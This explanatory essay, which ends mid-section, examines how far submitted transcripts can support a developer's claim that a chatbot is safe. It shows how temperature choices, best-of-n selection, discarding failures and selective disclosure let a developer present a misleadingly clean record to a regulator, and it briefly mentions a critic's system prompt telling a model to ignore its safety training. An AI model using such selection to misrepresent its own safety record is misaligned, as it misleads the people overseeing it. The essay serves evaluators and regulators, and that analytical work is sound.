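# What Submitted Transcripts Can and Cannot Show About an AI Model's Safety

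## What a submitted transcript is, and who controls how it was made

A transcript is the record of one exchange with an AI model. It contains the model's input and output, and sometimes its written reasoning and its calls to outside tools such as a web browser. Developers, litigants and researchers offer transcripts as evidence about whether a model is safe. Very often the party making the claim also generated the transcripts and picked which ones to show.

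Suppose a developer wants to persuade a regulator that its new chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon. It hands over 100 conversations in which a user asks for something dangerous and the chatbot declines. The developer is the submitter, the party that generates or selects the transcripts and wants them to support a claim. The regulator is the evaluator, the party that must judge the claim from what it receives. The regulator wants to know how often the chatbot misbehaves. How much the transcripts reveal about that depends on decisions the developer made before submitting them, and most of those decisions are not visible in the transcripts.

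### One prompt, many possible outputs

A language model does not keep a stored answer for each question. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, and Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Models*, describe generation as this loop, run over and over. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product:

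P(output | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

A prompt determines a probability distribution over a model's outputs, and a transcript records one sample from it, so running the same prompt again may produce a different output.

The rule for picking tokens also affects the transcript. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one.

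A toy example shows how much temperature can change the output of the same model on the same prompt. Suppose that after a dangerous request, the model gives probability 0.9 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.1 to a token that opens a helpful answer. At temperature 1, the helpful opening appears in 10% of runs. At temperature 0.5, the two probabilities become 0.81 and 0.01 before rescaling, and the helpful opening appears in about 1.2% of runs. At temperature 2, it appears in 25%. Under greedy decoding, which is the limit as the temperature goes to zero, it never appears.

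A failure rate is the probability that one output, drawn under stated prompts and settings, is unsafe by a stated test. Changing the prompts, settings or test can change the rate, so it is a little misleading to speak of "the model's" failure rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for example, considers harmful outputs that may be rare among a model's possible responses to a single query. It counts an output as harmful when a second model, used as a judge, scores it at 0.75 or above. A cutoff of 0.5 would give an equal or higher rate for the same outputs.

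### What the submitter decides

The developer in the example wrote the 100 requests. A blunt request for a nerve agent recipe is presumably easier to refuse than the same request written into the plot of a novel or spread over ten friendly turns. If all 100 requests are blunt, the regulator learns only how the model responds to blunt requests.

Whoever runs the model can also place instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. Readers of a transcript often do not see it. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used a system prompt in its experiments that told the model to be safety-conscious, refuse requests that would facilitate harm, and offer a safe alternative when useful. Someone who saw only the user's question and the refusal could not tell whether the model refused because of its training or because the system prompt told it to.

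The same experiments show how easily careful people lose track of their own settings. The researchers' software added a short directive about thinking to every system message for one of their two models, even in the condition meant to have no system prompt, so they renamed that condition "no safety prompt". They set the temperature to 0.2 and capped the length of the answers. They did not set a seed, the number that fixes a sampler's random choices so that someone can repeat a run, and they left several other sampling settings at the hosting company's defaults. They also did not record the exact model revision or the hardware. The researchers published these gaps, which a submitter with something to gain may not do.

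A rerun may not reproduce a transcript even when every setting is known. *The Safety Operator* (2026) ran a judge model at temperature zero, where sampling adds no randomness, but still took a majority vote over five passes, in part because small numerical differences remain between the servers that share the work. A mismatch between a submitted transcript and a rerun is therefore weak evidence of foul play on its own.

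With the newest commercial models, an outside evaluator may be unable to match a submitter's settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the public interface to Claude Opus 5 rejects any request with a non-default temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model's reasoning is on, and customers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. They choose a level of reasoning effort instead, which a submitter can also vary. These restrictions apply to users of the public interface, so a developer running its model on its own machines could produce transcripts at a temperature that no customer can select.

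A submitter also controls how many outputs it draws. It can run the same prompt many times, score the outputs and keep the best one, which is called best-of-n selection. It can also show some of its transcripts and withhold the rest, which is called selective disclosure. If the developer drew 50 outputs for each of its 100 requests and kept the safest output for each, a chatbot that complied with each request half the time would still almost certainly yield 100 refusals.

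Developers can select samples without meaning to deceive, and they have sometimes been open about doing so. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the text generator GPT-2, included a set of impressive samples. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted that staff had chosen them by hand, called this "meta-cherry-picking", and said it believed the samples were not too unrepresentative. According to the main text, getting a good sample took a few tries, and the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics. Readers could not have worked out that rate from the chosen samples. In an update that May, OpenAI released roughly 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and sampling setting, enough for outsiders to count how often the model wrote something reasonable. OpenAI selected the announcement's samples for quality, but a developer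 could select transcripts for safety in the same way without disclosing it.

Finally, the submitter can edit the transcript by dropping the opening turns of a conversation, trimming the tool calls, or leaving out the reasoning. Reasoning can also be missing unintentionally, because Claude Opus 5 returns empty reasoning blocks unless the customer requests summaries. Anthropic also lets customers have refused requests re-run automatically on another model, so a reader could mistake one model's text for another's unless the transcript records which model answered.

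### Authenticity, setting and representativeness

An evaluator holding the bundle of 100 conversations has three separate things to find out.

- **Authenticity:** did this model produce this text?
- **Setting:** did the model run as it runs for its users, with the same system prompt, sampling settings, tools and filters?
- **Representativeness:** what did the submitter leave out?

Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. The developer might prove that its chatbot wrote every word, but have run it under a strict system prompt that no customer will have. Or it might have used the right model and the customers' settings, but thrown away 4,900 outputs. It might also disclose every output it drew, but from a version of the model that it replaced before release.

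Submitted transcripts can be unrepresentative in two ways. The submitter may have left out other answers to the prompts it shows, or it may have left out prompts. A complete record of every sampled answer solves the problem of missing answers, but it can't show how the model would respond to questions nobody asked. An honest developer's transcripts can be as unrepresentative as a dishonest one's if the developer didn't think of those questions.

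European rules already touch on some of this. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it promise to send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the responsible regulator. The report includes the system prompt, which bears on setting, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which bear on representativeness. The AI Office can ask for more samples. But the developer runs the evaluation and draws the samples, so the AI Office has to take the developer's word that they are random.

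### Where transcripts stand among kinds of access

How well an evaluator can pursue these questions depends on what the developer lets it access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines types of access, drawing on security and software testing. The table uses these definitions, with submitted transcripts added at the top.

| Kind of access | What the evaluator can do |
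|---|---|
| Submitted transcripts | Read exchanges that the submitter generated or chose |
| Black-box | Write its own inputs, run them on the system and study the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see part of the inner workings, such as token probabilities or some internal activations |
| White-box | Inspect everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that training produced), and train it further |
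| Outside-the-box | Read documentation, code, data and internal test results, and get technical help from the developer |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model, but their definition still lets the auditor choose the queries. They argue that what an auditor learns this way definitively belongs to the system under audit, because the auditor sent the queries and observed the answers. A regulator given 100 submitted conversations neither sent the queries nor observed the model answering them. Submitted transcripts therefore give an evaluator less than black-box access, which would let it produce its own transcripts and count how many it drew. Whether queries are enough is disputed.

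Some audits rely on records by design. Cen and Alur discuss New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. Under the city's rules, auditors must work from historical data, which employers collected while using the tool, and may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. Employers may exclude some of the data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the exclusion. The hiring auditor still has better evidence than the regulator with its 100 conversations, because real applicants supplied the inputs for their own reasons, whereas the chatbot's developer wrote the prompts and chose which responses to show.

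The levels in the table are not strictly ordered, because a developer can give white-box access without sharing documents, or share documents without permitting queries. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates access to the model from information about it. It places the system prompt at the minimal level of disclosure, sampling settings at a middle level, and transcripts of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) at the most generous level. These are full transcripts of a developer's internal tests, which an outsider can use to check reported results and spot faulty methods. The 100 conversations look like the same kind of document, but the developer chose them. A submitter can also include things that black-box users never see, such as unabridged reasoning.

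Outside evaluators rarely get to choose their level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access to the leading models remains at the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box queries, and that evaluators rarely if ever receive model internals, training data or even basic documentation. Charnock and colleagues are slightly more positive, since some recent evaluators were able to read models' reasoning. Evaluators also have little time. The European Commission's code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but by Charnock and colleagues' account the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. An evaluator with so little access and time will rely heavily on what the developer provides.

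## How selection changes what clean transcripts prove

Suppose the developer wrote 100 requests, ran each one once at its customers' settings and submitted every answer, and all 100 were refusals. The regulator could then calculate an upper limit on how often the chatbot fails on requests like these. It could not calculate any limit from the same 100 refusals if the developer had been free to leave out failures.

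### What 100 honest draws would establish

If the failure rate is p, one draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^N. A high failure rate would make an all-clean sample very unlikely. The regulator can therefore look for the largest p at which an all-clean sample still has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With N = 100 the exact answer is 2.95%, and the shortcut gives 3%.

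Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explained it to surgeons, who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no catastrophic blood vessel injuries. The rule put the upper limit on the injury rate at 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch thought it "premature or even irresponsible" to declare a technique the method of choice based on one such series.

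The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate is above 3%, fewer than 5% of random samples of this size will come out clean. The probability that this chatbot's rate is below 3% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the regulator had reason to believe beforehand.

A ceiling of 3% is not very reassuring for weapons advice, and lower ceilings require many more clean draws. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs 299 clean draws to rule out a rate of 1%, 2,995 to rule out 0.1% and 29,956 to rule out 0.01%. Even those rates may be too high for a popular product. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that a model answering a million queries a day and failing on one in a million produces about one harmful output daily. Ruling out that rate would take about three million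 clean draws.

The table shows how often a sample comes out clean even without selection. The figure of 520 draws matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed.

| True failure rate | 100 draws | 520 draws | 2,100 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
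| 0.1% | 90.5% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

All of this assumes the draws are independent, but prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides N by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers within a template. In one of Kaur's examples, m is 25 and ρ is 0.1, so the divisor is 3.4. The developer's 100 conversations would then be about as informative as 29 independent ones, and the ceiling would rise to roughly 10%. The correction is approximate, but clustering always makes a clean sample easier to get.

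It also matters what N counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but readers can estimate only the share of prompts that led to a harmful one, not the share of all responses that were harmful.

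Some requests are harder to refuse than others, but the draws do not need to share one failure rate. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) derives bounds for independent trials with different probabilities. For an all-clean sample at 95% confidence, the bound reduces to the formula above, with p as the average failure rate over the prompts. Suppose the chatbot never fails on 97 of the requests but fails 60% of the time on each of the other three. The average is then 1.8%, and one pass through all 100 comes out clean 6.4% of the time. The regulator's 3% ceiling would be correct for the average, even though the chatbot would fail more often than not on three of the requests.

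Two further limits apply even to honest samples. First, the ceiling covers only failures that the test can catch. If the judge misses 40% of failures, a 3% ceiling on detected failures is a 5% ceiling on real ones. Second, the ceiling covers only the kind of prompt the developer ran. Kaur explains that a model's failures could all occur on requests that the test almost never includes but users make constantly. Without some argument connecting the test prompts to real use, a clean test sets no ceiling on failures in real use.

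### Discarding failures and redrawing

The rule of three also assumes that the bundle includes every draw. Suppose the chatbot fails 5% of the time on each request. An honest developer has a 0.95^100, or 0.6%, chance of getting 100 clean answers from 100 requests. A developer that discards each failure and reruns the request will always end up with 100 clean answers, after an average of about 105 draws (100/0.95), only five more than the honest developer made.

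A developer needs an average of N/(1 − p) draws to collect N refusals from a chatbot that fails with probability p. For 100 refusals, that is about 200 draws if the chatbot fails half the time and about 1,000 if it fails 90% of the time. Selection takes so few draws because the developer can discard outputs one at a time. If the developer had to show 100 consecutive refusals, it would need about 3,400 draws on average, even at a 5% failure rate.

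An honest sample of 100 transcripts has a 36.6% chance of being all clean if the chatbot's failure rate is 1%, and a 0.6% chance if the rate is 5%. An all-clean honest sample therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 62. If the developer filtered out the failures, the regulator would see 100 refusals at either rate, so the factor would be 1. The same is true for any pair of failure rates below 100%.

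Even a modest chance that the developer filtered the transcripts makes a clean bundle much weaker evidence. If the regulator puts that chance at one in ten, the probability of seeing a clean bundle is at least 10% whatever the failure rate, and the factor of 62 drops to about 4. The 3/N bound came from excluding failure rates at which a clean bundle has less than a 5% chance, and no such rates remain, except those so near 100% that the developer would run out of patience or money. Sending a million clean transcripts instead of 100 would not restore the bound.

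If the regulator knows how many draws the developer made, it can put limits on the share that were failures. Suppose the developer made M draws and shows N clean ones. The other M − N outputs could all be clean or all be failures, so the share of failures among the M draws is between zero and (M − N)/M. If the developer shows 100 clean outputs, that share is at most 4.8% with 105 draws but could be as high as 98% with 5,000.

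Economists face the same problem when people drop out of surveys. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) discusses an example from Charles Manski, who asked how likely a homeless person is to have a home six months later when interviewers can find only some of the original sample. The overall rate averages the rates for the people found and the people missing, weighted by each group's share of the sample. The survey doesn't record the missing people's outcomes, so the only safe course is to calculate the overall rate twice, assuming first that none of them have homes and then that all of them do. A larger survey doesn't narrow this range if the same share of people is missing. Likewise, the share of all draws that aren't clean could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, whether we see 50 clean transcripts from 100 draws or 5,000 from 10,000.

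The share of failures among the draws only estimates the failure rate, because even a complete record contains chance variation. If the regulator assumes that all five missing outputs of 105 draws were failures, the 95% ceiling on the failure rate is about 10%. That is over three times the ceiling for 100 unselected draws, but it is valid, and the regulator needs only one extra number to calculate it, the total number of draws.

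### Keeping the best of n

Instead of redrawing after each failure, a submitter can use best-of-n selection, which means drawing n outputs for each prompt and keeping the one their judge rates best. If the judge is perfect, the kept output is a failure only when all n outputs are failures. This happens with probability p^n, where p is the probability that a single output is a failure. A chatbot that fails on 20% of draws will show a failure under best-of-8 selection with probability 0.2^8 = 0.00000256, or about once in 390,000 prompts.

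The formula applies to each prompt separately, so using an average failure rate can mislead here too. Suppose the chatbot has a 20% failure rate because it always fails on one request in five and never fails on the rest. Best-of-8 selection then leaves 20 failures in a bundle of 100, since all eight responses to each of those 20 requests are failures. The developer can remove them only by replacing the requests, and the bundle will then omit the requests the regulator most needed to see.

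Real judges also make mistakes. At p = 0.2, if a judge passes every clean output and one failure in ten, 2.4% of the outputs it passes are still failures (0.02 out of 0.82). Drawing more outputs can't lower that share, because the judge can't tell the failures it passes from clean outputs. A submitter with only 100 transcripts to check can read them all itself, so the judge's errors protect the regulator mainly against large-scale selection.

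Selection also shifts which texts appear, and there is a limit on how far. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible output, take the ratio of its probability under selection to its probability under ordinary sampling, take the logarithm, and average over the outputs that selection produces. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that under best-of-n selection it is at most

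log n − (n − 1)/n

using natural logarithms. Earlier papers had treated this expression as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues showed that it can be far too high, using a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n selection cuts the chance of the worse output to 1/2^n, yet the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

The formula gives 1.20 for n = 8 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Suppose an evaluator knows exactly how likely the unfiltered model is to write any given text, and how the selection would have worked. The divergence is the average amount, on a log scale, by which one transcript moves that evaluator's odds from "honest" towards "selected". At the ceiling for n = 8, a typical transcript multiplies the odds of "selected" by about 3.3.

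A submitter that only wants to avoid failures is much harder to detect. Beirami and colleagues show that when the judge only discards failures, the divergence is log(1/w), where w is the probability that a draw passes. For a 20% failure rate that is 0.22, so each clean transcript multiplies the odds of selection by 1.25. This is the smallest divergence possible for outputs that never fail, because discarding failures leaves the clean outputs in their original proportions.

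Small factors compound over a bundle. At a 20% failure rate, 100 clean transcripts multiply the odds that the bundle was selected by about five billion. At 5% they multiply them by 169, and at 0.1% by only 1.1. Selection is therefore easy to detect when failures are common and the evaluator already knows how common they are. The regulator doesn't know this, because the failure rate is what it is trying to find out.

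### Why the text cannot settle it

Without the true rate for comparison, the regulator cannot solve this problem by reading the transcripts more carefully. Suppose a chatbot answers a request for weapon instructions with a curt refusal 60% of the time, a refusal plus a safe alternative 20% of the time, and the instructions 20% of the time. The developer discards any output that gives the instructions and samples again until one passes. Beirami and colleagues prove that this procedure gives every passing output its original probability divided by w, the chance that a single output passes, and gives every failing output a probability of zero. Here w is 0.8, so each transcript has a 75% chance of showing a curt refusal, a 25% chance of showing a refusal with an alternative, and no chance of showing the instructions.

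Now suppose a safer chatbot's own probabilities are 75%, 25% and zero, and an honest developer runs it once per request and submits everything. The two developers' transcripts have exactly the same distribution, so a test based only on the text will return any given verdict equally often in both cases, whether a person or a machine applies it. More transcripts make no difference, because the draws are independent in both cases and larger bundles therefore have the same distribution too.

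The safer chatbot could exist, because a model could generate the filtered distribution one token at a time. At each step it would multiply the probability of each candidate token by the chance that an answer continuing that way passes, then rescale the results. Nobody can calculate those chances exactly for a large model, but developers can train towards them, and Beirami and colleagues cite several efforts to teach models to imitate best-of-n selection. A regulator therefore has no grounds for ruling out that a developer simply built a chatbot that refuses.

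The developer may also run the same filter for its customers, checking each answer and redrawing the bad ones before anyone sees them. Its 100 refusals would then accurately represent the product's behavior. The transcripts would be identical in either case, so the regulator would need another source to learn whether the developer filters answers for customers or only for the submission.

### Lowering the temperature

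A developer can also get a clean bundle without discarding anything, by lowering the temperature on requests where the model leans towards a safe output. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give the standard temperature formula. For a choice between one unsafe and one safe token, with probability p of the unsafe one at temperature 1, it becomes

p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

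Sampling at temperature T raises the odds of failure to the power 1/T. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 changed the odds from 1:9 to 1:81, which reduced the failure rate from 10% to 1.2%. At temperature 0.2, the odds are 1:9^5, or 1:59,049, and the failure rate is 0.0017%.

With 100 draws at temperature 1, the developer would get a clean bundle about three times in 100,000 attempts. At temperature 0.2, it would get one 99.8% of the time and could truthfully swear that it had submitted every output. The 3/N bound would be correct for the failure rate at temperature 0.2, but of no use to a regulator whose citizens will use the chatbot at temperature 1.

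Lowering the temperature makes the unsafe token more likely when it is already the most likely one. If it has a 60% chance at temperature 1, it has a 69% chance at 0.5 and an 88% chance at 0.2. A developer who wants clean transcripts for such a request would do better to raise the temperature.

The calculation covers a single decision between two tokens, but a real answer involves hundreds of choices, so applying the formula to a model's overall failure rate would be a mistake. Suppose an answer contains ten separate points where the model has a 1% chance of going wrong. The overall failure rate is 9.6% at temperature 1 and about 0.1% at temperature 0.5, below the 1.2% that the formula gives for a single 10% decision. Or suppose the model is certain to fail on one prompt in ten and certain to behave on the others. Its overall failure rate is then 10% at every temperature.

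Karan and Du prove more generally that low-temperature sampling differs from raising the probabilities of whole answers to the power 1/T and rescaling. Their reasoning carries over to refusals. Suppose a model has one unsafe answer with probability 0.4, and two wordings of a refusal that share their first token and have probability 0.3 each. At temperature 0.5, the first tokens have weights of 0.4² for the unsafe answer and 0.6² for the refusals, so the model starts the unsafe answer 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers would instead give weights of 0.4² and 0.3² + 0.3², and the unsafe answer would appear 47% of the time.

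Real models also do not reach the formula's limit of zero. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) still found failures at temperature zero, and *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusals at that temperature sometimes changed from run to run, though less often than at temperature 1.

### What a single failure proves

Now suppose a critic of the developer submits one transcript, in which the chatbot explains how to make the weapon. If the transcript is authentic, it proves that the chatbot can fail under the settings that produced it. This holds even if the critic drew 10,000 outputs and threw away the other 9,999, because the model did write this one. But if the critic used a system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety training, the transcript proves only that the chatbot can fail under that prompt, and the developer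 could fairly reply that no customer's chatbot uses it.

The critic's transcript does not show how often the chatbot fails. For some of the queries in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, harmful outputs turned up only after 10,000 or more samples. When we don't know how transcripts were selected, a failure shows only that the failure rate is above zero, and clean transcripts show only that it is below 100%. One failure is enough to support the critic's claim that the chatbot can fail, but the clean transcripts don't establish the developer's claim that it rarely or never does, because the rate could still be almost anything below 100%.

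Kaur makes a similar argument about whether a model can produce a harmful output at all. If a testing procedure has a 1% chance of reporting a false failure, a reproduced failure multiplies by 100 the odds that the model can produce the output. When the output is rare, a clean result barely changes those odds, because a model that can produce it would usually test clean too.

Clean results can still be strong evidence when the evaluator knows the number of draws. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1% with one of 0.5%, given 520 independent prompts. A clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times. For rarer harms, one failure can be stronger evidence than a clean result. Between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor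 of only 1.3, while one failure favours the higher rate by about 1.5. These factors all depend on knowing that there were 520 prompts and that nobody dropped any results. Without that knowledge, a clean result favours neither rate, but one failure still rules out a rate of zero.

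## What a suspicious reader can still infer

The regulator can't tell from the transcripts alone whether the developer filtered them, but it knows that the developer wants approval, so it can ask what a developer with a worse chatbot would have submitted. Economists have studied this kind of reasoning since the early 1980s. In their models, a sender who wants to persuade a reader can hide evidence but can't fake it, like a developer that submits real transcripts and withholds others.

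### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose the regulator knows that the developer has run a standard test of 100 requests, and considers every number of failures from zero to ten equally likely. The developer can publish the result or keep it secret, and it wants the regulator's estimate of the failures to be as low as possible.

If no developer published, the regulator would estimate that each had five failures, the average. A developer with four or fewer would then do better by publishing. Once those developers publish, only developers with five to ten failures remain silent, and the regulator's estimate for them rises to 7.5. Developers with five, six or seven failures then do better by publishing too, which raises the estimate to nine. The developer with eight failures publishes next, and then the one with nine. Only a developer with ten failures has nothing to gain by publishing,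 so the regulator can infer that a silent developer had ten.

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what economists call the unraveling argument. Their result, as Gao (2023) summarises it in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, is that full disclosure is the only outcome when the reader knows that the sender has verifiable information and wants to prove that something is good.

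The same reasoning applies to individual transcripts. Suppose the regulator knows that the developer drew 25 outputs, but it receives only 20, all clean. The developer would have gained by including any other clean output, so the regulator should conclude that the missing five were failures, which the previous section treated only as the worst case. This conclusion is weaker if the developer might have had an innocent reason to withhold transcripts, such as private data in them.

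### When the reader does not know what exists

In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that unraveling stops when the reader isn't sure the evidence exists. In his model, the sender has a single piece of evidence with some probability, and a sender with no evidence can't prove that it has none.

In the example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test. A developer that got a bad result can stay silent, and the regulator can't distinguish it from one that never ran the test. The regulator's estimate for a silent developer settles at about 5.9 failures, so developers with five or fewer failures publish their results and those with six or more hide them. Developers can hide less when the regulator is more confident that the test was run. If the chance is 90%, the estimate rises to 7.8, and only developers with eight or more failures hide their results.

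Submitted transcripts are usually closer to Dye's case than to Grossman and Milgrom's. A developer can generate another transcript in seconds and can't easily prove that it didn't. Gao also describes later work by Hyun Song Shin, in which the reader doesn't know how much good and bad news the sender has. The sender then discards all the bad news, so the reader sees only good news, like a regulator who receives 100 refusals.

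Gao extends this to large datasets, where readers can more easily check that the data are real than that they are complete. The sender can drop any observations, and the reader doesn't know how many there were originally. Gao finds an equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own) where senders with bad data drop observations until the rest look like the complete dataset of a sender with better data.

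A few failures in a bundle of transcripts don't prove that the bundle is complete. For example, suppose a chatbot fails on 20% of outputs, and its developer has drawn 10,000 outputs, 2,000 of them failures. To imitate a chatbot that fails 1% of the time, the developer can submit all 8,000 clean outputs and only 81 of the failures.

To imitate a safer chatbot, the developer has to leave out nearly a fifth of its data, and the regulator can see how much it receives. If the regulator knows that the developer drew 10,000 outputs, it can tell that 1,919 are missing. But if the developer might have drawn only 8,081, the regulator can't distinguish this bundle from the full record of a safer chatbot. In Gao's model, the people harmed by this are honest senders with good results and little data, because readers doubt them too. The more uncertain the reader is about the amount of data, the more senders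 can gain by imitating. As that uncertainty vanishes, the outcome approaches the one under full information.

Knowing the number of draws therefore helps the regulator even if it never sees the missing outputs. The developer may also want the regulator to know the number. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that announces one experiment and reports its outcome, but can then run more in secret and reveal only the outcomes it likes. If the reader knows that the sender can run at most three extra experiments, the sender can run three uninformative ones and reveal them all, which proves that it is hiding nothing. If the reader doesn't know the maximum, the sender may have no way to prove this.

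In a chatbot version of their main example, the regulator refuses a release if it thinks the chatbot is less than one-third likely to be safe, allows a full release above two-thirds, and allows a limited release in between. The developer's public test leaves the regulator at 50%, which is enough for a limited release. The developer could now secretly run a conclusive test and publish the result only if the chatbot turns out to be safe. It would then get a full release if the chatbot is safe and keep the limited release if it isn't. But a regulator that expects this will become more suspicious when no further result is published. If the public test had left the regulator at 75%, the developer would already have its full release and no reason to run secret tests. Dai and colleagues prove that if a sender's best public experiment can leave the reader undecided in the way the 50% result does,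 some kinds of uncertainty about the number of extra experiments make the sender worse off in every equilibrium.

The sender may also create doubts by revealing too much. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) points out that when a sender reveals an unexpected experiment, the reader may reconsider how many experiments the sender could run. For example, a developer that adds a flattering, unplanned test to its submission also shows that it runs unplanned tests.

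A legal duty to report everything may not remove the uncertainty. Dai and colleagues cite a review of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to report results to American authorities. Only about 41% of the trials met the one-year deadline.

### When selection helps the reader

A reader who knows how much selection took place can sometimes learn more from selected evidence than from the same amount of random evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows when this happens.

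Suppose each test score is the sum of a product's true quality and some random noise. The sender draws ten scores and reports the highest, and the reader knows this. The highest score will overstate the true quality on average, but the reader knows by how much and can subtract the excess. The accuracy of the resulting estimate depends on how widely the highest score varies around its own average.

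If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten scores has a standard deviation of 0.59, so it measures quality more precisely than one random score. If the noise follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.24, and the reader would prefer a random score. Di Tillio and colleagues show that the Gumbel distribution is the boundary between these two cases. With Gumbel noise, taking the highest of k scores adds log k to the typical score and leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged, so the reader neither gains nor loses.

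Their exact condition for a single reported score uses F, the probability that the noise falls below a given value. Selection always helps if the logarithm of −log F is concave (curves downwards) and always hurts if it curves upwards. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues describe the helpful case as noise whose upper tail is no thicker than the Gumbel distribution's and whose lower tail is no thinner. When the upper tail is thin, the highest scores bunch together, and the reader can infer the true quality from them. With normal noise, a reader who knew the number of draws could infer the quality almost perfectly if that number was large enough.

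The 2018 draft also shows that, with Gumbel noise, selection is harmless if the reader knows the number of draws, k. Any uncertainty about k makes the reader strictly worse off, because they no longer know how much to subtract. With normal noise and an equal chance of one draw or two, the reader does worse than if they knew which, but still often does better than with one random draw, unless they leaned strongly towards approval beforehand.

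A regulator judging refusals can't expect the same benefit. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is informative because a better product can always score a little higher. A pass/fail test has no score above a pass, and most chatbots can pass at least once in ten tries. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) note that the 2021 results don't cover evidence that takes only a few distinct values. They show that if the sender can disclose only a fixed number of such items, the reader learns almost nothing once the pool to choose from is large enough.

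Selecting the best of several outputs can make pass/fail evidence more informative, but selecting from too many makes it less informative. Suppose the regulator wants to distinguish a chatbot that fails on 50% of outputs from one that fails on 99%. A single random output is clean 50% of the time for the better chatbot and 1% for the worse one. The best of five is clean 97% and 5% of the time, which separates them much better. The best of 1,000 is clean over 99.99% of the time for both, so the regulator learns almost nothing. When failures are rarer, selecting from even a few outputs can make the evidence less informative. With failure rates of 1% and 20%, one random output is clean 99% and 80% of the time, and the best of two is clean 99.99% and 96% of the time.

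A demanding reader has the most to lose from selective reporting. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) describes a researcher who tests a drug on one patient in Milan and one in Copenhagen and reports only the better result. Each patient would score 0 or 1 without the drug, and the drug adds 0 or 1 in each city. If separate coin flips determine these values, a reader who sees a score of 2 from a single honest test should estimate the drug's average effect across the two cities at 0.75. If the reader knows that 2 was the better of two results, the estimate should drop to 0.71.

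A reader who needs an estimate of at least 0.72 would therefore never approve the drug, however good the result. Both sides lose, and the researcher would be better off if it could promise not to run the second test. Some less demanding readers gain from the selection, because if the better score is 0, they can be sure the drug did nothing in either city. A regulator worried about weapons advice is presumably one of the demanding readers.

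### Choosing between senders

All these senders want as favourable a judgement as possible. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) considers a sender who also cares about the truth but wants the reader to act slightly differently than the reader would choose to. The sender has many true anecdotes and can pass on only one. A rational reader knows the direction of the sender's bias and corrects for it, so the sender can't mislead the reader on average.

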